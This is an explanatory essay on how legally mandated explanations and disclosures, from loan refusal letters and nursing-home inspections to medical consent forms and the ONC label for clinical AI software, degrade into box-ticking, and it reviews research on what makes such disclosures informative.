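# When explanation requirements become box-ticking in deployed AI systems

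## What explanation requirements are and how they turn into a formality

An explanation requirement is a legal duty to say how or why someone reached a particular decision. For example, a bank may have to give reasons for refusing a loan, or a public agency for stopping a benefit. Such duties existed long before AI. They matter more now because lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use AI systems to make or prepare many of these decisions, and often neither the staff nor the person affected can understand how the systems work. Legislators have responded with new duties to explain. AI systems can also write the explanations, in fluent prose and at almost no cost.

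Explanation requirements are a kind of mandated disclosure, a legal duty to give another party information. Other examples are nutrition labels, the interest rate on a loan contract, and the warning that American police give a suspect before questioning. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred such duties, which bind pawnshops, dog breeders, travel agencies, colleges and many others. These duties typically apply when an inexperienced person faces an unfamiliar choice and has to deal with a specialist who knows more and has their own interests.

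An explanation requirement differs from most of these duties because nobody can write the explanation in advance. A manufacturer can print the same nutrition label on every box of a cereal, but the reason for refusing a particular applicant has to come from that applicant's file.

An explanation requirement involves three parties. The discloser must give the explanation, the recipient is the person it is for, and the checker is the regulator or auditor who verifies that the discloser has complied. When an AI system makes or supports the decision, the discloser is normally the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), not the developer who built it.

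Box-ticking is compliance that meets the form of a duty while telling the reader little or nothing about the case. It is harder to deal with than plain disobedience. A lender that sends no letters is obviously in breach, but a box-ticking lender can show the checker a letter for every refusal, sent on time, with something under each heading.

### What makes a disclosure informative

A disclosure is informative if it is true, changes when the facts change, and lets its reader predict, check or do something they otherwise could not. Two invented letters show the difference between an informative disclosure and an uninformative one. Suppose a lender refuses a woman's request for $15,000 to buy a delivery van.

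In a standard letter, the lender might write, "After careful review of the information available to us, we regret that your application does not meet our current lending criteria." This is true, but the lender could send the same sentence to an applicant with no income, one with a forged payslip, or one who missed a payment in March. The letter gives the woman no figure to check, and she cannot tell from it what to change or whether a smaller loan would be approved.

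In a specific letter, the lender might write: "Your debt repayments of $1,150 a month take 46% of your monthly income of $2,500. Our limit is 40%. We would have approved the loan if your repayments were $1,000 or less." This letter would fit hardly anyone else. The woman can check it, and may notice that the $1,150 includes a debt she cleared in the spring. She can predict that reapplying next week will fail if nothing changes, and she knows she has to cut her repayments by $150 a month.

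The specific letter might still give a false reason. Suppose the lender's scoring software refused her because of her postcode, and a clerk or another program picked out the debt figure afterwards because it was over the limit and sounded reasonable. The numbers in the letter are all correct and specific to her. Nothing in it warns her that debt wasn't the reason, so she pays some off and applies again, and the lender refuses her again.

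So a reader can apply part of the test, but the rest usually requires somebody else. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014), a review of the economics and psychology of disclosure, distinguishes information that outsiders can verify from information they cannot. A laboratory can measure the calories in a hamburger, but nobody can measure whether a doctor sincerely believes that a patient suits a clinical trial or says so for the referral fee. The reason for a decision combines both kinds of information. The woman's repayments are on record, but testing the claim that the lender refused her *because of* them requires access to how the lender decides.

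### From a broad aim to standard text

Explanation requirements do not usually start out as formalities, but they can become formalities without anyone intending it. Most of the steps that lead there are reasonable for the people who take them.

Legislators begin with a broad aim, for instance that a borrower should understand her loan, and must then put it into words that people can follow and enforce. Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe a range from a general standard, such as whatever a reasonable patient would want to know, to a fixed script, such as the police warning. A general standard leaves disclosers guessing, and those who fear punishment protect themselves by disclosing everything they can think of. A fixed list removes the guesswork, but it works only if its drafters could foresee what all the different readers would need.

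Broad standards tend to be replaced by long lists of specific ones. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), which compares nursing-home inspection in the United States, England and Australia over some two decades, describes how this happened in the United States. An inspector fails one home on a broadly worded standard and passes a similar home nearby. The failed home complains of inconsistency, and its trade association asks for a tighter standard. Consumer groups agree, because they think vague standards are hard to enforce. Lawyers and medical researchers are trained to distrust vagueness. Legislators can satisfy all these groups by splitting the broad standard into two narrow ones, and some years later they split those. By 1986 there were more than 500 federal standards for American nursing homes, and most states had added at least as many of their own, whereas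 Australian inspectors of the period worked with 31.

A list of required items leads to a template with a space for each, and disclosers badly want one. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued rules on how lenders should comply with the Truth in Lending Act of 1968. Ben-Shahar and Schneider quote a legal scholar who found these rules so complex that the bank's own pamphlets on compliance did not comply. Lenders facing such rules want a form that no court can fault. Sometimes the law provides a safe harbour, a form or procedure whose use counts as compliance. This protects honest disclosers from being punished for a slip, but it also discourages them from adding anything, because a lender who changes the approved wording to tell an applicant more loses the protection.

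Checkers can confirm in a few seconds that a letter exists and has something in each space. To find out whether the reason is true, they have to open the file, reconstruct the decision and perhaps question whoever made it. With limited time and about a thousand rules to check, American nursing-home inspection teams looked for problems and found rules under which to record them. The team leader then marked all the remaining standards as met without reading them. According to Braithwaite and his co-authors, that was the process at its best. One inspector estimated that the teams used about a tenth of the state rules repeatedly and never used most of them.

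The homes adapted to what inspectors looked at. "You can achieve paper compliance without real compliance," an administrator told the researchers. Where inspectors counted attendance at social activities, staff wheeled in sleeping residents. In one very bad home, the researchers found blank record sheets that a doctor and a pharmacist had already signed. After an earlier round of enforcement, the same home had to set goals in each resident's care plan. It chose goals that nobody could fail to meet, such as smoking in the bedroom only three days a week.

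Inspectors' instructions may discourage them from checking more than the paperwork. When New York State evaluated new inspection protocols in the 1980s, one inspector was supposed to judge the treatment of a pressure sore from the patient's chart. The inspector instead watched the staff give care, and concluded that the care was inadequate and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this bedside observation as an incorrect departure from the protocol because it made two inspectors' ratings disagree.

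Recipients could in theory do the checking themselves, but they mostly don't read what they are given. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, gives the example of an American mortgage. The federal consumer finance agency carefully redesigned its disclosure form, and the new version did well in laboratory tests, but it is one of at least 50 forms, easily more than a hundred pages, that a borrower gets when signing for a mortgage. No single agency has the power to reduce the total. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture on which every law-maker grazes another animal without counting the rest. The same thing has happened with privacy policies and hospital consent forms.

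This part of the argument does not fully apply to explanations. Someone who has just lost a loan or a benefit has far more reason to read the letter than someone clicking through a website's terms has to read those. But she has no way to judge the letter, because she sees only the decision in her own case. She cannot compare her letter with other people's and discover that they all contain the same sentence, and she cannot rerun her application with one figure changed.

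As a result, hardly anyone reports an error. Someone given a false but believable reason does not know there is anything to report, and anyone who suspects an error will seldom find a lawyer to take the case. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosers risk little by obeying only the letter of a mandate, since most failures to disclose injure nobody enough to provoke a lawsuit.

When no one complains, texts grow more alike. A lawyer drafting a notice has good reason to copy one that has already survived an inspection and no reason to try a new one, and vendors sell the same forms to a whole industry. The result is boilerplate, standard text that organisations reuse across cases or firms with little change. If a scandal then reveals that the text was useless, lawmakers commonly respond by adding items to the list. Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that mandates tend to grow and rarely shrink.

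Several of these steps appear together in the Clery Act, an American law on campus crime that Congress passed after a student was murdered in her dormitory. It requires about 6,600 colleges to publish a yearly security report with three years of crime statistics and a set of policy statements. The counting rules are intricate. An aggravated assault counts once per victim, for example, but a robbery of five people by one robber counts once. An expert who audits the reports said she had never found a campus in full compliance, and some experts suspected that many colleges just import the numbers from a program sold to campus police. The reports give totals, not rates, so readers cannot easily compare a large college with a small one, and a college that encourages students to report crimes looks more dangerous than one that doesn't. When the law still required printed copies, a woman who visited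 first-year dormitories on delivery day saw bins full of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider take nearly all of this from one 2009 newspaper article, so it is testimony rather than measurement. It does show that a disclosure can give different numbers for every college and still tell readers very little.

### The discloser's arithmetic

A simple inequality describes the choice that a discloser faces with each letter. Let C be the cost of finding and writing a true explanation, p the chance that someone catches a false or empty one, and F the penalty that follows. Standard text costs a few cents, so it can count as free. Then standard text is the cheaper choice whenever

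C > p × F

Suppose a true explanation costs a lender $40, because a member of staff has to open the file and work out what decided the case. If the lender sends standard text instead, it has a 0.1% chance of being caught and a penalty of $5,000 if it is, so the expected penalty is 0.001 × $5,000 = $5. Sending standard text therefore saves an average of $35 per letter. With 100,000 refusals a year, the lender would spend $4 million on true explanations or expect to pay $500,000 in penalties.

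Reversing the choice would take a large change in at least one of the three numbers. The penalty would have to rise above $40,000, the chance of being caught would have to rise above 0.8%, or the cost of a true explanation would have to fall below $5.

The chance of being caught is the chance that someone examines the letter multiplied by the chance that they notice what is wrong with it. Suppose, again for illustration, that checkers examine 5% of letters and notice a false one 2% of the time, because they look only at whether the text is there. That gives the 0.1%. If they examined every letter this superficially, the chance would rise to 2% and the expected penalty to $100, enough to make honesty cheaper, but they would need twenty times as many inspections. If they still examined 5% of letters but looked hard enough to catch half of the false ones, the chance would be 2.5% and the expected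 penalty $125. Deeper checks on a small sample can therefore catch more false letters than shallow checks on all of them, provided that a deep check finds out whether the reason was true.

The drift described above affects every term. Long lists and complex rules raise C. Checking only that an explanation exists lowers p, as does recipients' silence. A safe harbour can reduce p to zero for the text it covers. If the law accepts the sentence about "current lending criteria" as an explanation, even a careful checker has nothing to catch. AI makes text that sounds specific nearly as easy to produce as boilerplate, but this does not by itself make the true reason easier to find out. It also means that checkers can no longer recognise an empty letter because it is the same as all the others.

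The inequality omits some motives and benefits. Many disclosers comply because it is the law, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider acknowledge, and some who cut corners have decent reasons, such as a doctor who would rather spend the time on treatment. A true explanation can also benefit the discloser by preventing a dispute or revealing a faulty rule, and that benefit should be subtracted from C. The formula is still a fair guide to large organisations that budget for sending letters but not for making sure they are true.

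### Competing accounts of the cause

Researchers who have studied this kind of failure describe it in largely the same way, but they disagree about who is mainly responsible and therefore about what could be done.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider attribute the failure of mandated disclosure mainly to the recipient. In their view, it assumes that people want to make every important decision themselves by gathering and weighing the facts, and people do not live like that. Law-makers and disclosers fail too, and since a disclosure works only if all three succeed, disclosures rarely work. They conclude that law-makers should give up mandated disclosure. However, they are criticising standard disclosures, in which a law-maker has packaged the information in advance for everyone. An explanation requirement, as written, asks for something different. If it is followed properly, it might avoid much of their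 criticism, but the criticism applies again when disclosers turn explanations into standard text.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman and her colleagues trace the problem to how organisations and courts respond to each other. In *The endogeneity of legal regulation*, Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999) argue that organisations help shape the law as well as react to it. When a law is unclear, organisations and their professional advisers work out a response that looks rational and resembles the legal system, such as an internal grievance procedure modelled on a court. The procedure spreads because it seems sensible, and courts then come to recognise it as a sign of compliance. In American harassment law, judges first mentioned employers' grievance procedures in passing and later treated them as relevant. In two 1998 decisions, the Supreme Court accepted them as part of a defence. The law becomes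 endogenous, meaning that its content comes partly from the organisations it was supposed to govern.

For explanations, this account is more troubling than the inequality, in which the discloser fears a penalty that someone else defines. If Edelman and her colleagues are right, an industry that settles on a convenient form of letter may eventually persuade courts and regulators that such a letter counts as an explanation, and a bigger penalty would then achieve nothing. *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014), an article on the same model, gives regulators a larger role because they and firms work out the meaning of an open-ended rule together. This leaves a regulator more room to insist on a stricter reading before the convenient one is established.

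Michael Power, a professor of accounting, writes about the people who do the checking. In a passage of *The Audit Society* (1997) that Braithwaite and his co-authors quote, he warns about a society that puts too much into "shallow rituals of verification" and neglects other ways of finding things out. Auditors need something to audit, so organisations produce records that auditors can follow. Power (2021), *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, develops this into a model of the audit trail, the chain of documents from an event to the auditor's desk. Keeping the trail disposes people to produce more records of the same kind. Power (2024), *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, uses the model to answer critics of the original book, who had questioned how the effects it described persist and change. In the 2021 model, auditing can also add to the value of the work, and Power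 does not think that it must corrupt what is audited.

Braithwaite and his co-authors call the general condition ritualism, a term they take from the sociologist Robert Merton. It means accepting the official means to a goal while losing sight of the goal. They list about ten varieties, among them rule ritualism (writing a rule instead of solving the problem) and documentation ritualism (getting the documents right but not the care). In their account, almost everyone contributes. After a scandal, a minister needs to show that it cannot happen again, a campaign group needs a victory to report to its members, and a journalist needs a simple story. A new rule satisfies all of them and costs the state almost nothing, because inspectors get no extra time to check it. The demand for reassurance then passes from the minister to the agency, the inspector, the manager of the home, the nurses and the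 care assistants, and paperwork is sent back up the same chain.

The researchers differ most sharply from related work over vague rules. They found that 31 broadly worded standards produced more consistent ratings than a thousand precise ones, the reverse of what common sense suggests. They measured how far independent raters of the same Australian home agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement was between 0.93 and 0.96 for total compliance scores, and between 0.77 and 0.89 even for the standard that a home should be "homelike". Agreement among American inspectors on their much more specific rules was extremely low. They suggest this is because an Australian team could keep 31 standards in mind, went through them one by one, wrote down the evidence for and against each, and then had to give the home's managers reasons for every rating in person.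 If the team had no evidence on a standard, the gap became clear at that point and they went back to collect some.

The figures alone do not prove that fewer rules cause better inspection, because the United States and Australia differ in many other ways and the researchers, who had spent years studying the Australian system, plainly admired it. The observations of what inspectors did with a thousand rules are stronger evidence, because they show how a long rule book affects inspection. They also suggest why Ben-Shahar and Schneider took a gloomier view of general standards. A lender's lawyer has to interpret a vague duty alone, months before any case arises, and will write something defensive that covers everything, whereas an inspector interprets it on the spot, with the evidence in front of her and a manager who can answer back. An explanation requirement that sets a broad duty to give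 the real reason may therefore be workable if somebody looks at actual cases, but otherwise the explanations are likely to become boilerplate.

### Whether better design can prevent it

Research on disclosure policies offers more hope, because some of them worked. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen American and international "targeted transparency" policies, from company accounts to school report cards. Some succeeded, but many were ineffective or even harmful because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. An earlier article, *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006), found that the most important condition for success is that the information becomes part of the everyday decisions of both users and disclosers. For example, some diners avoid restaurants with poor hygiene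 grades, and owners who lose customers clean their kitchens.

The law professor Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, uses that example against Ben-Shahar and Schneider, whose book he was reviewing. One study found that food-borne illness fell by 20% after Los Angeles made restaurants post hygiene grades. A later study of San Diego and New York found no health benefit. Nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A, and in New York a restaurant's score in one year had little to do with its score in later inspections, so the posted grade was a poor guide to its hygiene. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite both studies as evidence that accurate grades are hard to achieve. Bubb thinks the better response is to ask what Los Angeles did differently and to repair the inspections, as the later study also recommended. He expects that an honest weighing of costs and benefits would lead to the repeal of many existing disclosure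 mandates, and he objects only to a presumption against all of them.

Bubb is also skeptical of the more hopeful books. Fung and her co-authors judged six of the eight policies they studied closely to be moderately or highly effective, but Bubb doubts that three-quarters of all mandated disclosures are anywhere near that effective. Fung and her co-authors also say little about whether another kind of regulation would have done better.

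He has good evidence that a mandate can add something the market would not. Before 1990, American producers usually put nutrition labels on low-fat salad dressings and left them off fatty ones. Shoppers could have inferred that an unlabeled dressing was fatty, but evidently many did not, because sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly when the law made labels compulsory. The labels worked even though their format was standard. Each gave a measured quantity that differed from bottle to bottle, and shoppers could act on it in a second.

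The hygiene grade and the salad dressing may be of limited use as models for explanations. Both work because customers compare products and take their money elsewhere. People don't choose lenders by the quality of their refusal letters, and someone who has lost a public benefit has no other agency to go to. Customer pressure is therefore mostly missing, and the quality of explanations depends more on the checker.

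Disclosure can also do good without influencing readers, by changing how the disclosers themselves behave. Loewenstein and his co-authors collect cases in which this happened though the public hardly reacted. They call it the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer confesses because he imagines that the police can hear his victim's heart beating. Most studies of calorie counts on menus find little or no effect on what customers order. But researchers who compared menus between 2005 and 2011 found that five fast-food chains with restaurants in places that required calorie counts had added more healthy main dishes than four chains elsewhere. For energy labels on appliances, there is likewise weak evidence that shoppers respond and stronger evidence that manufacturers do. In the European Union, so many appliances reached the top grade, A, that regulators had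 to create A+ and A++.

The effect has limits. Average calories per main dish changed similarly in the two groups of chains, apparently because the highest-calorie dishes gained calories while healthy ones were added. The authors, who describe themselves as strong proponents of disclosure, suspect that sellers overestimate how closely the public is watching, and they ask whether the effect will last once sellers find out. Disclosure can also make conduct worse. In some experiments, advisers who had declared a conflict of interest felt freer to give biased advice.

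If explanation requirements have a telltale heart effect, it would be most valuable inside the lender's office. Staff who have to write that the software refused a woman because of her postcode may decide to change the software before they send the letter. This can happen only if the duty makes someone find out the real reason. A lender that picks a sentence from a template can meet every deadline without anyone learning about the postcode.

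## Medicine: consent forms, declared conflicts of interest and labels for clinical software

A doctor's duty to inform a patient before treatment is the closest of the older disclosure duties to an explanation requirement. It concerns one person's case, and the doctor is usually in the room to answer questions and notice confusion. The duty is meant to give the patient a real choice. In an example from Ben-Shahar and Schneider, a man with prostate cancer should hear about surgery, radiation, chemotherapy and watchful waiting before he chooses one.

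American courts developed this duty during the twentieth century. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old patient that a back operation carried roughly a 1% risk of paralysis, because he thought such news might deter patients from surgery they needed. The patient was paralyzed. The appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would consider important, even if other doctors usually don't.

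### How the signature replaced the conversation

The duty in *Canterbury* is to talk to the patient, which leaves no record. If a patient sues three years later, she and the surgeon may remember the conversation differently, and a signed form helps settle the dispute. The form is also much easier to check than what the patient understood.

Some states give signed consent forms legal weight. In Texas, a state panel lists the risks that doctors must disclose for many common procedures. If a doctor puts the listed risks in writing and the patient signs, courts presume that the disclosure was adequate unless the patient proves otherwise. This presumption gives doctors little legal reason to find out whether the patient understood the form.

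*Hospital Informed Consent for Procedure Forms* (Bottrell, Alpert and colleagues, 2000) examined 540 forms from 157 American hospitals. Only about a quarter covered all four basic elements: what the procedure is, its risks, its benefits and the alternatives.

A consent form with little information would matter less if the doctor discussed the decision well with the patient. *Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice* (Braddock et al., 1999) examined 3,552 decisions from 1,057 recorded visits to primary care doctors and surgeons. Its standard for a complete discussion was lower for a routine blood test than for an operation, yet only 9% of the decisions met it. Doctors described the treatment or test in 71% of cases but checked the patient's understanding in 1.5%.

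In *Informed Consent: Why Are Its Goals Imperfectly Realized?* (1980), Cassileth and colleagues questioned 200 cancer patients within a day of their signing consent forms for treatment. Most thought the form's purpose was to protect the doctor, and 40% had read it carefully. Only 60% understood the purpose and nature of the procedure, and only 55% could name even one major risk.

### Long forms and satisfied signers

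Consent forms for medical research have been studied more than those for ordinary treatment, partly because an ethics board has to approve each one. The boards also publish model wording. Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003), in *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability*, collected model wording from the websites of 114 American medical schools. On average, this wording required a reading level between the tenth and eleventh grades. Sixty-one of the schools had set a target reading level, between the fifth and tenth grades, and their own wording exceeded that target by an average of 2.8 grades.

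Reading-level formulas are crude because they mostly count syllables and measure sentence length. Length is a simpler measure, and recent consent forms are very long. Emanuel and Boyle (2021), in *Assessment of Length and Readability of Informed Consent Documents for COVID-19 Vaccine Trials*, found that the forms for four large vaccine trials averaged 8,333 words, about 35 minutes of reading at an ordinary pace. The shortest had more than 7,800 words.

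The best evidence on consent forms comes from asking patients what they agreed to. *Quality of Informed Consent in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Joffe et al., 2001) surveyed 207 patients who had recently joined a trial. Ninety percent were satisfied with the consent process, and most considered themselves well informed. But 70% did not recognize that the treatment was unproven, 63% did not recognize that taking part might carry extra risk, and a quarter did not realize that trials are done mainly to benefit future patients. A hospital that only asked patients whether they were satisfied would have missed these misunderstandings.

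Tam and colleagues (2015) pooled 103 studies in *Participants' Understanding of Informed Consent in Clinical Trials over Three Decades*. About 76% of participants knew that they could leave at any time. Only about half understood that chance would decide which treatment they got (52%) or what a placebo was (53%), and 55% could name at least one risk. The studies used different questions and counted different answers as correct, so the exact percentages deserve limited trust. The trend is more informative, because understanding did not improve over the thirty years even though ethics boards, templates and readability targets all multiplied.

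### A summary at the front

In 2017, American regulators tried to improve research consent forms by revising the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people. Since January 2019, consent has had to begin with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. Researchers must organize this opening so that it is easy to understand. The revised rule also requires sponsors of federally funded clinical trials to post a consent form on a public website.

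The rule sensibly sets an aim and leaves the researcher to decide which facts matter for a given study, since the consent form for a sleeping pill trial should open quite differently from one for a trial of a last-resort cancer drug. But the regulators added the summary without removing or limiting anything behind it, so a team can comply by placing two new pages in front of the old twenty.

There is less evidence on how researchers applied the rule than on the older forms. Solomon, Mozersky and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Use of Optimal Formatting and Plain Language When Presenting Key Information in Clinical Trials*, surveyed about 1,300 researchers who work with older people or people with dementia. Respondents reported using plain language in 63% of their summaries and helpful formatting in 42%. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably lower. Respondents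 named their ethics boards as one of the obstacles, which suggests that the boards still preferred familiar wording after the rule changed. The vaccine forms of 2020 show that forms could still be very long after the rule took effect. They are an imperfect test of the rule, though, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drug trials, had not yet adopted the same requirement for privately funded trials.

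### Advisers who declare an interest

Consent law assumes that the doctor's advice is honest, but it may not be if a drug company pays the doctor or the hospital earns more from surgery than from waiting. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that when nobody can verify the advice, a law can still require the adviser to declare any conflict of interest. Patients can then discount the advice. However, an experiment suggests that this requirement can backfire.

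Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly and from a distance, and the researchers paid them for accuracy. Each also received a written suggestion from an adviser, another volunteer who had examined the jar up close. The researchers paid some advisers according to how accurate the estimator was. They paid the others more the higher the estimator guessed, and they told some of the estimators paired with these advisers about this incentive.

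| How the researchers paid the adviser | Average advice | Average estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the estimator's accuracy | $16.48 | $14.21 | $2.27 |
| For a high estimate, kept secret | $20.16 | $16.81 | $3.35 |
| For a high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made estimators more suspicious, so they took $2.67 more off the advice ($6.02 instead of $3.35). But advisers who knew that the estimators had been warned raised their suggestions by $4.00, so the estimates ended up $1.33 higher than when the conflict was secret. Estimators did worst and advisers did best when the conflict was disclosed.

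The estimators learned from the warning that the advice was too high but not by how much, so each had to guess at a correction without seeing what the adviser had seen. A patient who hears that her surgeon consults for the maker of an implant is in much the same position. She might look for another surgeon, but she cannot work out how far to discount the recommendation.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers repeated the finding with estimates of house prices and identified two causes. Advisers exaggerated strategically because they expected recipients to discount their advice, and people judged biased advice to be less morally wrong once the recipient had been warned. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found a third problem. People trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, since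 refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone else, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

These results have limits. The volunteers were strangers who would not meet again, and the advisers in the coin experiment had no reputation to protect and could not turn down the payment, whereas many doctors can. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports that when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict, those who would have to disclose it avoided it more often. This is the telltale heart effect again, and it suggests that disclosure works better for conflicts people can avoid than for those built into their pay.

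Real patients also react less to disclosure than laboratory volunteers do. In *Patient Responses to Physician Disclosures of Industry Conflicts of Interest* (2021), Rose, Sah and colleagues report a randomized trial with about 1,900 patients who had appointments with doctors paid by industry. Some patients received a letter beforehand disclosing the payments. The letters left patients better informed about the payments but had no detectable effect on their trust in the doctor or on whether they kept the appointment. The trial did not record what the doctors advised, so it can't show whether declaring an interest makes doctors more willing to give biased advice.

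### What helps people understand

Of the methods tested for improving consent, the most dependable involve another person. Flory and Emanuel (2004), in *Interventions to Improve Research Participants' Understanding in Informed Consent for Research*, reviewed 42 trials. Videos and computer presentations improved understanding in only 3 of 12 trials, rewritten forms in 6 of 15, and longer discussions with staff in 3 of 5. Testing participants and then going over their mistakes raised scores in all 5 trials of that method. Flory and Emanuel were wary of this last result because some of the trials reused the practice questions in the final test.

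Nishimura and colleagues (2013) pooled later trials in *Improving Understanding in the Research Informed Consent Process* and measured the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. Longer discussion raised understanding by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had the longer discussion understood more than about 70% of those who had the ordinary one. Multimedia raised understanding by 0.30, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Improved forms raised it by 1.73, which would put the average reader above about 95% of the comparison group. Such a large effect is hard to reconcile with the earlier review, in which most rewritten forms made no measurable difference. It probably reflects a few trials in which the original form was very poor or the test closely followed the new wording.

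In repeat-back, or teach-back, the doctor explains the operation and then asks the patient to describe it in her own words, including what could go wrong. If she leaves something out or gets it wrong, the doctor explains that part again and asks once more. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent for Medical and Surgical Procedures* (Glaser and colleagues, 2020), a review, found that discussion combined with repeat-back or a short test improved understanding in all three trials that used it, compared with 6 of 14 trials of written material. Interactive computer programs improved understanding in 11 of 13 trials, so these methods may work because the patient has to respond, whether to a person or to a screen.

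Repeat-back may still improve comprehension only slightly. In *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010), Fink and colleagues randomly assigned 575 patients at seven American veterans' hospitals to consent with or without repeat-back. Average comprehension was 71% with it and 68% without. The hospitals already used a computerized consent program, which may have left less room for improvement, and the staff followed a script. Repeat-back also adds a few minutes to each discussion, and the hospital gets no credit for that extra time from a checker who looks only for the signature.

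If a doctor uses repeat-back, asking the patient to explain the operation, and writes down her answer, a later reader can see whether she understood the operation. A signature shows only that she had a form in front of her. A hospital could also reduce repeat-back to a checkbox ("patient verbalized understanding"), and the record would then be worth no more than the signature.

### The label on clinical software

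AI tools reached hospitals before these problems with consent were solved. The first large American attempt to make the tools transparent was a label from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies the software hospitals use for patient records. Certification is nominally voluntary, but hospitals need certified software for parts of the Medicare program, and Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that certified software is used by over 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

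The rule, known as HTI-1, covered "predictive decision support interventions", which are tools that learn from past data to produce a prediction or recommendation, such as an alarm that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Developers that chose to supply such tools had to let users see a set of facts about them, which ONC called source attributes and many others called a model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), there were 31 source attributes from January 2025. They covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was meant for, its known risks and limits, the data behind it, how well it performed, and how the developer had validated it and would maintain and monitor it. Developers also had to manage the risks of the tools they supplied.

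The California Attorney General's Office (2026) aptly compared the cards to a nutrition label. A source attribute describes the tool and is the same for every patient. A nurse can learn from it that the developer tested the sepsis alarm on adults in city hospitals, but not why the alarm went off for a particular patient. The rule was therefore a mandated disclosure, not an explanation requirement. Nutrition labels also worked on salad dressing because shoppers could choose another product, whereas a nurse on a night shift cannot choose another alarm.

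ONC proposed to abolish the label after less than a year. In its HTI-5 proposal in the Federal Register (2025), ONC said it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at, recorded or changed a single source attribute. It also had no evidence that the label had led any hospital to drop a bad algorithm or test one on its own patients. In HTI-1, ONC had predicted that better sepsis tools alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing. It also accepted developers' complaint that the rule applied to them but not to many other technology companies selling similar tools. Another reason was that the administration had ordered agencies to review rules it saw as barriers to American leadership in AI.

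The statement about doctors and nurses means that nobody had published a count of how often they read the label, although it sounds like a finding that they never did. The claim that clinicians lack the time or training to use it came from developers, who wanted to be rid of the duty. Yet the same proposal contains figures on the use of another function, which combines a patient's medication lists from different hospitals. Developers had reported that customers of Epic, the largest of them, reconciled 66 million medications in this way, and that clinicians using Oracle's software rejected 2.69 million a month. Developers can therefore count how often a function is used when a program requires it. Before deciding that model cards were useless, ONC could have asked how often anyone opened one.

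The claim is still probably right about bedside staff. Some patients only skim the consent form for their own cancer treatment, and they have more reason to read it than a doctor has to study how an alarm was validated. The better objection is that ONC considered the wrong readers. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments on the proposal opposed the removal, and some argued that the label was for the hospital committees that buy software and monitor its safety. Such a committee could ask for the attributes before a tool went live and later compare the tool's performance with the developer's promises. It would need to read them perhaps twice, so a low count of readers would not show that the label had failed.

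ONC nevertheless released the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026) reported in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it was much less sweeping than the proposal. ONC removed 14 of the program's 60 certification criteria instead of the planned 34, but it still dropped the source attributes and the risk-management duty, effective December 28. From then on, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to require them in its contract, which a large hospital system can insist on more easily than a small clinic. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, welcomed several of the changes while it was still studying the text. The government expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion.

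The United States has ended the label requirement, and no one appears to have measured whether hospital committees used the label or whether what developers wrote in it was true. Not knowing whether the labels were true is the more serious gap, because a committee can do nothing useful with a false accuracy figure.

Records from a Medicare pilot show how AI handled real insurance requests, which a developer's description of the tool could not have shown. In the pilot, called WISeR, private companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare will pay for certain treatments in six states, and they earn part of their fee from the savings on denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. According to Nonalgorithmic, the records show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that approvals reached 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians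 therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not (22 of every 38). That figure does not by itself show that the AI was faulty, because a system may be designed to send every doubtful request to a person. Medicare also demanded corrections from four of the six companies, some for late decisions or apparently wrong denials.

### Explanations for patients

The software label was not meant for patients, and the doctor who is supposed to explain an AI recommendation to them may have little to pass on. *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes a radiologist whose software marks a spot on a lung scan as 87% likely to be cancer. She gets the score and a colored map of the areas that influenced it. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, she realizes that she has no reason to give him.

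European law gives some patients a right to ask for an explanation of this kind. Ankolekar argues that an explanation can formally satisfy this right even if no patient can use it. The clinician may not understand the output, or may already have deferred to it, in which case the clinician just repeats the machine's conclusion. Between 22% and 58% of people in the EU report difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. More technical detail would probably make things worse, because overloaded patients tend to stop following and leave the decision to the doctor.

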